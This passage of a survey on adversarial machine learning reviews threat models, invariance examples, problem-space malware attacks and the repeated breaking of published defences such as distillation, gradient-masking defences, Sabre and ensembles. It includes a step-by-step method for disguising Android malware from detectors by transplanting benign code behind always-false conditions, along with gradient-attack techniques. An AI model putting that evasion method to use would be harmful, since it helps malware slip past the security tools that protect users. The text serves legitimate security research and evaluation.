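Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers the standard rules describe. They distinguished five "action spaces", or sets of inputs an attacker is free to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
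| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would strike a person as real | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to fool the filter, but the viewers want to watch the match and will accept cropping or a refilmed television screen. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker had to keep the change undetectable, and found no convincing example. A subtle change would often help, for example because the attacker could use it for longer before anyone noticed. But an attacker who failed with a subtle change could still try an obvious one or start from a different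 input.

They also examined the examples other papers gave as motivation, most commonly a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Somebody who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Another example was a license plate altered to fool traffic cameras. A driver who contests a ticket gets a human review of the photograph, so it would make more sense to make the plate unreadable to people as well.

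An unsuccessful search does not rule out a setting where attackers need to keep their changes small, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that one may turn up. Small changes can also be harmful even when attackers have other options. Researchers have since misrouted malware inside Gmail's scanning system by changing a few bytes of each file. A defender therefore has to worry about small changes along with everything else an attacker might try.

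An attacker can also succeed without changing an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 5% to 13%, the attacker needs about 8 attempts on average instead of 20. Gilmer and colleagues found that many of the defences they reviewed raised this error rate, and argued that researchers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure unless they can show otherwise.

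Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, in a separate subsection of the same paper. He thought the total number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find them, whether they were repeatable and whether they also worked on other models. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If that share is q, a defence is worthwhile when

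q / (1 − q) > (increase in ordinary error) / (reduction in error under attack)

In one comparison, a defence was preferable to an ordinary classifier only if attackers who followed the standard rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure depends on error rates measured with a single ten-step attack, but the method is sensible and would work equally well with a more realistic attacker.

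Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should either study attackers who have more freedom, preferably ones who threaten a real system, or keep the small changes and present the work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. They exempt from this criticism earlier work on spam that limited the number of changes for a realistic reason.

### Changes that the budget forbids

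Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but wherever a black pixel was next to a white one, a value may change from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ change possible. The standard rules therefore exclude a change that any attacker could easily make.

Gilmer and colleagues tried some obvious changes to the inputs of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken this classifier within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues altered the background as they liked but left the digit and the pixels close to it alone. The digits were still easy to read, but accuracy fell to 0%. In an even simpler attack, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the classifier, and the median number of attempts before an error was 6.

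Increasing ε until the budget covers these images would not help. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a budget that large would also cover images of other digits.

### Changes that the budget should not permit

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that budgets already in use had this problem. Write O(x) for the label that people would give to an input x. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer f(x), and researchers assume that O(x) stays the same. An *invariance* adversarial example x* does the reverse:

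f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

If an attacker turns an image of a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers 3, this counts as a success for the defence under the standard rules.

One illustration starts with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in ℓ2 distance, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A good classifier should keep its label when the noise is added and change it when the pineapple replaces the bird, but a classifier required to withstand all changes up to size 19 must keep its label in both cases. With a smaller limit, the classifier could meet the requirement and still be fooled by the noise.

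Tramèr and colleagues produced such examples automatically by taking a test digit and searching the data for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used the difference between the two images to build a change that stayed within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a label other than the original.

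| Change to the image | Share of images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 (about 25 of 784 pixels altered) | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.4 | 88% |

They gave the ε = 0.4 images to a certified classifier, whose developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of the test images correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

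Defences can make this problem worse. Among the ε = 0.3 images whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with the labelers on 33%, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. This comparison uses few images, but in the other tests too, every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a classifier can ignore such large changes and still score well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are centered and straightened. Crude features that survive large changes, such as the number of bright pixels, therefore predict the class better than they would for handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

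A budget of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every pixel of every image the same mid-gray, and no classifier could tell the images apart. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For color photographs, they cite weaker but similar evidence. A change of 16/255 can be enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain, and one of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Some defences had aimed to withstand changes of 32/255, and a later study with human participants found that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 also produce some images that no longer match their labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a small enough ε, but the budget then covers even less of what an attacker can do.

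### When the input is a program

An image with a few altered pixel values is still an image. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) explains why programs are different. If an attacker replaces a call to WriteFile with a call to ReadFile, the program does something else or crashes. It is also not clear what counts as a small change to a program. ReadFile performs a different operation on the same medium, while RegSetValueEx performs a similar operation on a different medium (the Windows registry), and neither is obviously closer to WriteFile.

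The attacker also has to get from feature space back to problem space. Suppose φ is the procedure that computes features from a program. An attacker who knows the classifier can work out which feature values would evade it, but there may be no program that has exactly those values, and gradients cannot pass through φ to show how to write one. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the attacker's task as a search for a sequence of transformations T that turns a real object z into another real object T(z), subject to four kinds of constraint:

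- *Available transformations.* What can the attacker do to the object? An attacker might be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics.* The new object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
- *Plausibility.* The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
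- *Robustness to preprocessing.* The changes must survive whatever happens before classification, such as compression of an image or removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker had no wish to alter. A new function call, for example, needs valid parameters and may need other code to support it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η:

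φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here x is the original feature vector and δ is the change the attacker wanted. The side effects may raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

A toy malware detector adds up feature weights and flags any program that scores above 0. A malicious program scores 2. Deleting a feature worth +2 would bring the score down to 0, but the malware does not work without it. Its author therefore adds four features that are typical of harmless programs, with weights of −0.6, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. In feature space this gives a score of −0.1, and the program passes. In the real file each addition has a side effect worth +0.1, so the score is 0.3, and the author has to make a fifth addition to avoid being flagged.

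| Additions | Score in feature space | Score of the real file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 (−0.6) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 (−0.5) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 (−0.5) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 (−0.5) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 (−0.5) | −0.6 | −0.1 |

If each side effect changes one feature, the file that finally passes differs from the original in ten features. Suppose a researcher tests this detector with a budget of three feature changes. If the budget allows deletions, the detector fails because of a deletion that no attacker could make. If it allows only additions, the score never drops below 0.4 and the detector looks robust, but the malware author still evades it because they have no reason to limit themselves to three changes.

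Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose on features. Feature-space analysis is therefore still useful, because if it shows that a detector has no weakness under those constraints, no problem-space attack can succeed. The attacker can turn any such feature-space attack into a problem-space attack if every permitted feature change can be made in a real object, which is roughly true of images but rarely true of software.

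### Transplanting harmless code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked Drebin, the Android malware detector from the previous section, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker in their experiment knows everything about the classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 500 features that count most towards "harmless" and, for each, extract up to five working pieces of code that contain it from harmless apps.
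2. Put each piece into a minimal test app to see which other features it brings along. Discard it if its overall effect is to make an app look malicious.
3. For a given malicious app, rank the remaining pieces by how far they would lower its score, and select them in that order until the predicted score is low enough. Skip any piece that needs more than one new permission or a dangerous one.
4. Transplant all the selected pieces at once and check that the detector now accepts the app.

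The transplanted code sits behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so it should not interfere with the malware. The condition is written so that analysis tools cannot easily tell that it is always false, which stops them from deleting the code as unreachable.

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They split the apps at random rather than by date so that drift could not help the malware evade detection. For every malicious app that a detector had caught, except those on which the transplantation software crashed, they produced a version that the detector accepted. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than 2,000.

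Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the resulting apps were hardly more unusual than those that got past Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes had overstated Sec-SVM's robustness. Sec-SVM was also worse at detecting unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM only 4,108. The test set attack, which submits malware without altering it, would therefore have succeeded about 31% of the time against Sec-SVM, compared with 10% against Drebin.

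To check that their altered malware still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the apps on an emulator, which they described as a smoke test. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked more thoroughly in *DroidBreaker*. They ran the original attack code on 100 malicious apps and got four altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. After they repaired one fault, all the apps could be installed, but none of the 50 they ran worked. After a second repair, all 50 ran without a fatal error, but only 32 made the same calls to the Android system as the original malware (the paper also gives this number as 38). The attack also had larger side effects than expected, changing an average of 20.7 features per app against Drebin instead of the estimated 5.0.

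Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack. They tested on an Android 11 phone rather than an emulator, which may account for some of the failures. The repaired attack still evaded both detectors every time, so the evasion result holds, but only about two thirds of the apps they ran kept working. Attack papers need to show that an altered program still does its job, and starting it once is weak evidence of that.

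### The case for keeping the norm

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the standard rules and the certificates based on them. They concede that a norm budget restricts attackers in ways that reality does not, and that it can also give attackers too much power by assuming they control every value of the input. They still think it is worth studying, for three main reasons.

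Some researchers argue that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for using a classifier where security matters. This is convincing for images and a small ε, because an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes will fail against this attacker. The argument fails for malware, because many small changes in feature space do not correspond to any working program, and a detector could fail the norm test without being vulnerable to a real attack. The requirement is also wrong if ε is large enough to change the true class, as with the MNIST digits.

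They also argue that nobody can write down a general definition of "means the same to a person". Researchers could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A lemma from Tramèr and colleagues supports their argument. Suppose we had a distance under which every input was closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. We could then classify every new input correctly by taking one labeled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest one. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly.

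A proof about images may well have to use a crude measure of similarity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, fairly calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Experiments are less restricted. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of changes that clearly preserve content, such as altered backgrounds, and keeping some families out of training to test whether the classifier is robust to those too. For malware, an experiment can check directly whether a modified program still steals passwords, without a theory of similarity.

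Finally, Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. This is right about methods. For example, a limit on the angle of rotation is a norm budget on a single number, so similar mathematics applies even though the set of all rotated versions of an image is not an ℓp ball. It is much less clear that a classifier trained against small pixel changes will also resist other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did, but other results are less encouraging. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020), training against PGD cut the success rate of PGD attacks by 55% and that of one attack on image content by 22%, but did not help against changes of color or style. *TaFD* (2026) argues that resisting small pixel changes and resisting other changes conflict as training goals, because the first requires resistance to fine local changes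 and the second requires insensitivity to large, meaningful ones.

(Mangal and colleagues also list benefits outside security, such as models that are easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. Gilmer and colleagues would have no quarrel with that, since it is the kind of motivation they recommended.)

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training classifiers for security applications on unrealistic adversarial examples protects them against realistic attacks. If it did, hardening would be much faster, because a realistic attack on Windows malware took 45 seconds per example, while PGD, which produces unrealistic examples, took 0.002 seconds.

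Training on unrealistic examples worked very well for detecting botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack altered traffic features while preserving the relations between them, such as total bytes being equal to the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of the PGD examples preserved such relations, but on one dataset, training on them still raised accuracy under the realistic attack from 0% to 100%. In a test on film reviews, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. Training on misspelled words raised accuracy from 12% to 20%, while training on a different synonym attack raised it to 28%. For malware, the unrealistic examples gave little or no protection.

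Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the changes each attack made. In the botnet data, PGD moved the features in nearly the same direction as the realistic attack, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In the malware data, the two attacks moved the features in different directions, and PGD made much smaller changes. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only three applications, and the botnet result comes from one realistic attack that altered features rather than actual traffic.

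A defender also cannot tell whether training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, will work without producing some realistic ones to compare. An Android malware benchmark described in *DeepTrust* (2025) sensibly scores detectors separately on altered feature vectors and on altered apps that must still function. Even in the second test, the attacker can change at most 100 features.

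## Why did so many published defences fail?

Many published defences did not resist even small ℓp changes, and doing so would not have made a classifier secure. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. The original papers reported good robust accuracy, but the true figure was often close to zero.

### Defensive distillation

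A neural network computes a score z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used this to build a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second network on the first network's probabilities, and set the temperature back to 1 to use the second network. On MNIST digits, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues explained that distillation had made the gradients used by the attack 10³⁰ times smaller.

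The explanation was right, but it also shows why the defence was weak. Suppose the network trains at T = 100 and gives the correct class a score of 500 and the only other class a score of 0. During training the softmax divides both scores by 100, and the correct class gets a probability of 99.3%. At T = 1 the other class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in the number format most neural networks use. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress. But lowering T does not change which class scores highest for any input, so the network still misclassifies the same inputs.

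*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) modified a standard attack by scaling the scores back down before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack made a distilled network assign a chosen class to 96.4% of MNIST images by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distilled networks resisted such attacks no better than unprotected ones.

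Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped develop the defence, published new experiments within days. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that distillation still stopped the attack from their original tests and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. Both attacks relied on the gradients that distillation had shrunk, so the results did not answer the criticism.

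*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. High-confidence adversarial examples also transferred to distilled networks, and a transfer attack needs no gradients from the defended network.

The researchers who proposed distillation later revised it, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the revision as an attempt to deal with numerical instabilities. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that by then they were recommending distillation mainly because the defender does not have to generate adversarial examples. That saves computation but doesn't show that the defence is secure.

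### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, which seemed easier than classifying them correctly. They looked for properties that distinguish altered images from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, all published within about a year, and evaded every one.

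The detectors had mostly been tested on adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools both, using a loss that also rewards a low detector score. Carlini and Wagner chose a suitable loss for each detector. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know about them. The properties they relied on belonged to particular attacks rather than to adversarial examples in general.

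Combining detectors did not help much. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several combinations, including a group of recently proposed detectors, and found them barely harder to defeat than their components.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

By 2018, researchers commonly tested defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and new defences seemed to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined all nine papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients.

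**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. For example, a classifier might take a single number x and assign class A below 0.6 and class B from 0.6 upwards. The defence rounds x to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it. An input of 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and gets class A. A slightly larger or smaller x also rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is exactly zero, and PGD never moves or finds an adversarial example. Yet adding 0.04 to the input gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and gets class B.

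The answer is to use a differentiable substitute. Athalye and colleagues call their method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and on this example it works as follows:

1. Run the defended classifier on x as it is, with the rounding.
2. When computing the gradient, pretend that the rounding step returned its input unchanged, which gives it a derivative of 1.
3. The gradient now shows that a larger x brings the input closer to class B, so move x up by 0.02, to 0.54. This still rounds to 0.5.
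4. Repeat. At 0.56 the rounded value is 0.6, and the class changes.

Without the defence, the attacker would have needed to move x by 0.08 instead of 0.04. Rounding therefore made this input easier to attack, even though it made the standard attack fail completely. It does make an input of 0.62 harder to attack, because it moves the real boundary from 0.6 to 0.55. The substitute should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the first step, the attack became far less effective or failed.

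**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw may say little about the next draw. The attacker should therefore average over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation of the input and f the classifier's score, then

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

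so the mean of the sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the average score. Suppose the true slope is 1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw points the wrong way 42% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has noise of only 0.5 and points the wrong way about 2% of the time.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the input through a long loop of computations, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each step doubles it, it grows by the same factor. If the loop g cleans up an input x, the attacker can look for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). Searching over z instead of x then avoids differentiating through the loop.

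### What was left of the ICLR defences

The following table gives the results for the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. The percentages are accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Original claim | After the new attack | Why the original test missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% on CIFAR-10; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training | The authors designed their own attack for the encoded inputs, and it was weak |
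| Input transformations: compresses images or rebuilds them from clean patches | Over 60% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 0% | The white-box attacks could not cope with random and non-differentiable steps |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality: measures distances to neighboring inputs | Detects adversarial examples and is hard to evade | 5% | The authors' adaptive attack failed, but ordinary high-confidence adversarial examples get through |
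| Stochastic activation pruning: switches off neurons at random | More robustness for a slight loss of clean accuracy | 0% | The attack took one step, using one random draw |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% on ImageNet | 0% | The attack covered only a small, fixed set of random patterns |
| PixelDefend: moves an image towards more probable ones before classifying it | 46% on CIFAR-10 | 9% | The authors thought an attack through the whole defence was too difficult |
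| Defense-GAN: rebuilds the image with a generative network | Removes adversarial changes to MNIST digits | 55% | The rebuilding loop made gradients hard to use |

In several cases the authors had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. The paper on random resizing called an attack over more random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using EOT, and the altered images fooled the classifier even when they counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

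The results for thermometer encoding had also contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the original paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier can do whatever a less informed one can, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. The encoding even made adversarial training less effective. An adversarially trained network kept about 50% accuracy without the encoding but 30% with it, because the encoded network had trained only against that weak white-box attack.

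Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because it rebuilt images imprecisely. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generative network could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these examples unchanged, but the real version's errors spoiled many of them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

Some researchers disputed how much they had claimed. Ma and colleagues said they had not intended local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the input transformations, suggested that rebuilding images from patches might work better against an attacker who does not know the exact procedure. That may be true, but Athalye and colleagues had tested each defence under the threat model in its own paper.

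The two other papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. A variant trained on adversarial examples from an earlier network kept 15% at about half that ε, close to the 16% its paper reported after a strong attack.

### Thirteen more

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. Each had been published at a leading machine learning conference, and its developers had attempted such tests. Developers of twelve defences confirmed the results.

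One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. This makes the output jump as the input changes, so the gradient at a single point is a poor guide for an attacker. The original paper reported about 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack used many random points around the input to estimate which direction to move it, and reduced accuracy to less than 1%.

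Few of the thirteen defences required a new kind of attack. In a published review of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a NeurIPS referee noted that most fell to BPDA, to EOT or to PGD with better settings. A few fell to attacks that use only the predicted class. Some of these tools had been public for two years, and the researchers who proposed the defences knew that they had to adapt their attacks, but they stopped searching too early.

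Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in their 2020 study for their value as teaching examples, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was worthless. Athalye and colleagues' count of seven failures out of nine is better evidence of how common the problem was, because they took every paper of a given type from one conference.

### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time at ε = 8/255, compared with 29% against earlier defences. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke Sabre by changing one line of code. Sabre's developers revised their code three times, and each time another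 one-line change broke it.

| Version of Sabre | What hid the gradient | Change to the attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The test used BPDA on a filter that already had a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Rounding added | An imitation of rounding had a gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Rounding to eight levels | The gradient was zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
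| Rounding removed | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

In the second version, the CIFAR-10 classifier rounded each pixel to the nearest 0.1, as in the example above. Sabre's recommended setting for MNIST rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, and the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. This is weak evidence for Sabre, because an earlier study had found that such rounding alone limited attacks to a 13% success rate. When Carlini rounded MNIST pixels to the nearest 0.1 instead, the attack always succeeded.

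The Sabre paper describes its defence as robust to adaptive attacks, which readers would have taken to mean attacks designed against Sabre itself. In a reply to the initial criticism, which Carlini prints, its authors said they had understood the term to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

The reply also addresses a reported accuracy of 92.66% under attack at ε = 0.5. The classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack cannot be that high, because this budget lets an attacker turn every image the same gray. The reply accepts this argument but answers that an attack would not necessarily find such a change, in effect conceding that the figure measured the attack used and not the classifier's robustness.

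### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed much more promising. It gives a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. It also makes a prediction from each of many layers inside the network, because a picture of a dog altered so that the whole network classifies it as a car may still be classified as a dog from the middle layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

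Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence, without adversarial training, reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured this with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Changes made to fool the classifier also tended to look like the target class, as they often do with robust classifiers, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

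Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked it at the same budget, ε = 8/255. They added one technique at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
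| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance. CrossMax and the random noise had both masked the gradient. A simple check would have raised suspicion about the original attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered the classifier so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, that attack found one in only 60% of cases.

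The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the intended limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures given above.

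Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than the corrected 14% but less than half of the original claim. Fort argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because people make the same mistake. When a lecture audience saw altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible answers, most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the classifier had. Two images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own changes looked meaningful while others did not.

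The causes have changed little since 2018. Rounding and randomness still hide gradients, and Zhang and colleagues got around both using only existing techniques. Standard attack software has become much stronger, but authors can become overconfident in a defence because it withstands software that was not designed to break it.

### How the claims got through review

A claim of robustness is much harder to confirm than to refute, because a single working attack refutes it, while confirming it requires ruling out every attack the threat model allows. Referees also had limited means of testing defences themselves. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, only four of the nine ICLR defences had complete public source code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code but could run the code for only 46, mostly because the rest relied on outdated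 software libraries or lacked instructions.

This is a reasonable excuse for the referees of a paper like *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which reported high but plausible figures. It does not excuse the acceptance of Sabre. Besides the impossible result at ε = 0.5, Sabre reported that a speech classifier was 84% accurate on ordinary recordings and 96% accurate under attack. Carlini gave a language model images from the paper and a published checklist for such evaluations, and it identified both problems. (Sabre's authors objected that generative models should not judge research papers, but Carlini had checked the model's answers.) Carlini suspects that referees are more tempted by claims of near-perfect robustness than by claims of a small improvement.

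Researchers have little academic incentive to check published work. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many. Even these papers can be criticised for lacking novelty. One NeurIPS referee counted it as a weakness that the attacks on the thirteen defences used known techniques, while another thought the paper important because it showed the "low quality" of the defence papers that conferences accept.

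A small group of people has done much of this checking. Nicholas Carlini is an author of every re-evaluation described here, but readers don't have to take the results on trust. Anyone with the altered images and the defended classifier can measure the size of the changes and count the errors. Carlini sent the Sabre team the images from the fourth attack, and reports that they were unwilling to test them.

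## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

Random testing is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. If a classifier fails on one in a billion random changes to its input, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain why a test of robustness has to imitate a determined attacker. Its guidelines set out a testing procedure based on how earlier defences had failed. Nine researchers wrote it, including some who had built defences, such as Papernot and Mądry, and some who had broken them.

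### From the threat model to the attack

Researchers should first state the threat model, including the exact budget if there is one. Without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially refuted, for example by replacing the whole image. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a defence is meant to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 distance, larger changes that fool it may show that it has little practical use, but they do not refute the claim. The first re-evaluation of the multi-resolution ensemble accidentally used an attack that exceeded the budget.

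The threat model should specify that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they keep the key secret but assume that everyone knows the algorithm. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret too, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and that attackers cannot work it out by querying the classifier. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

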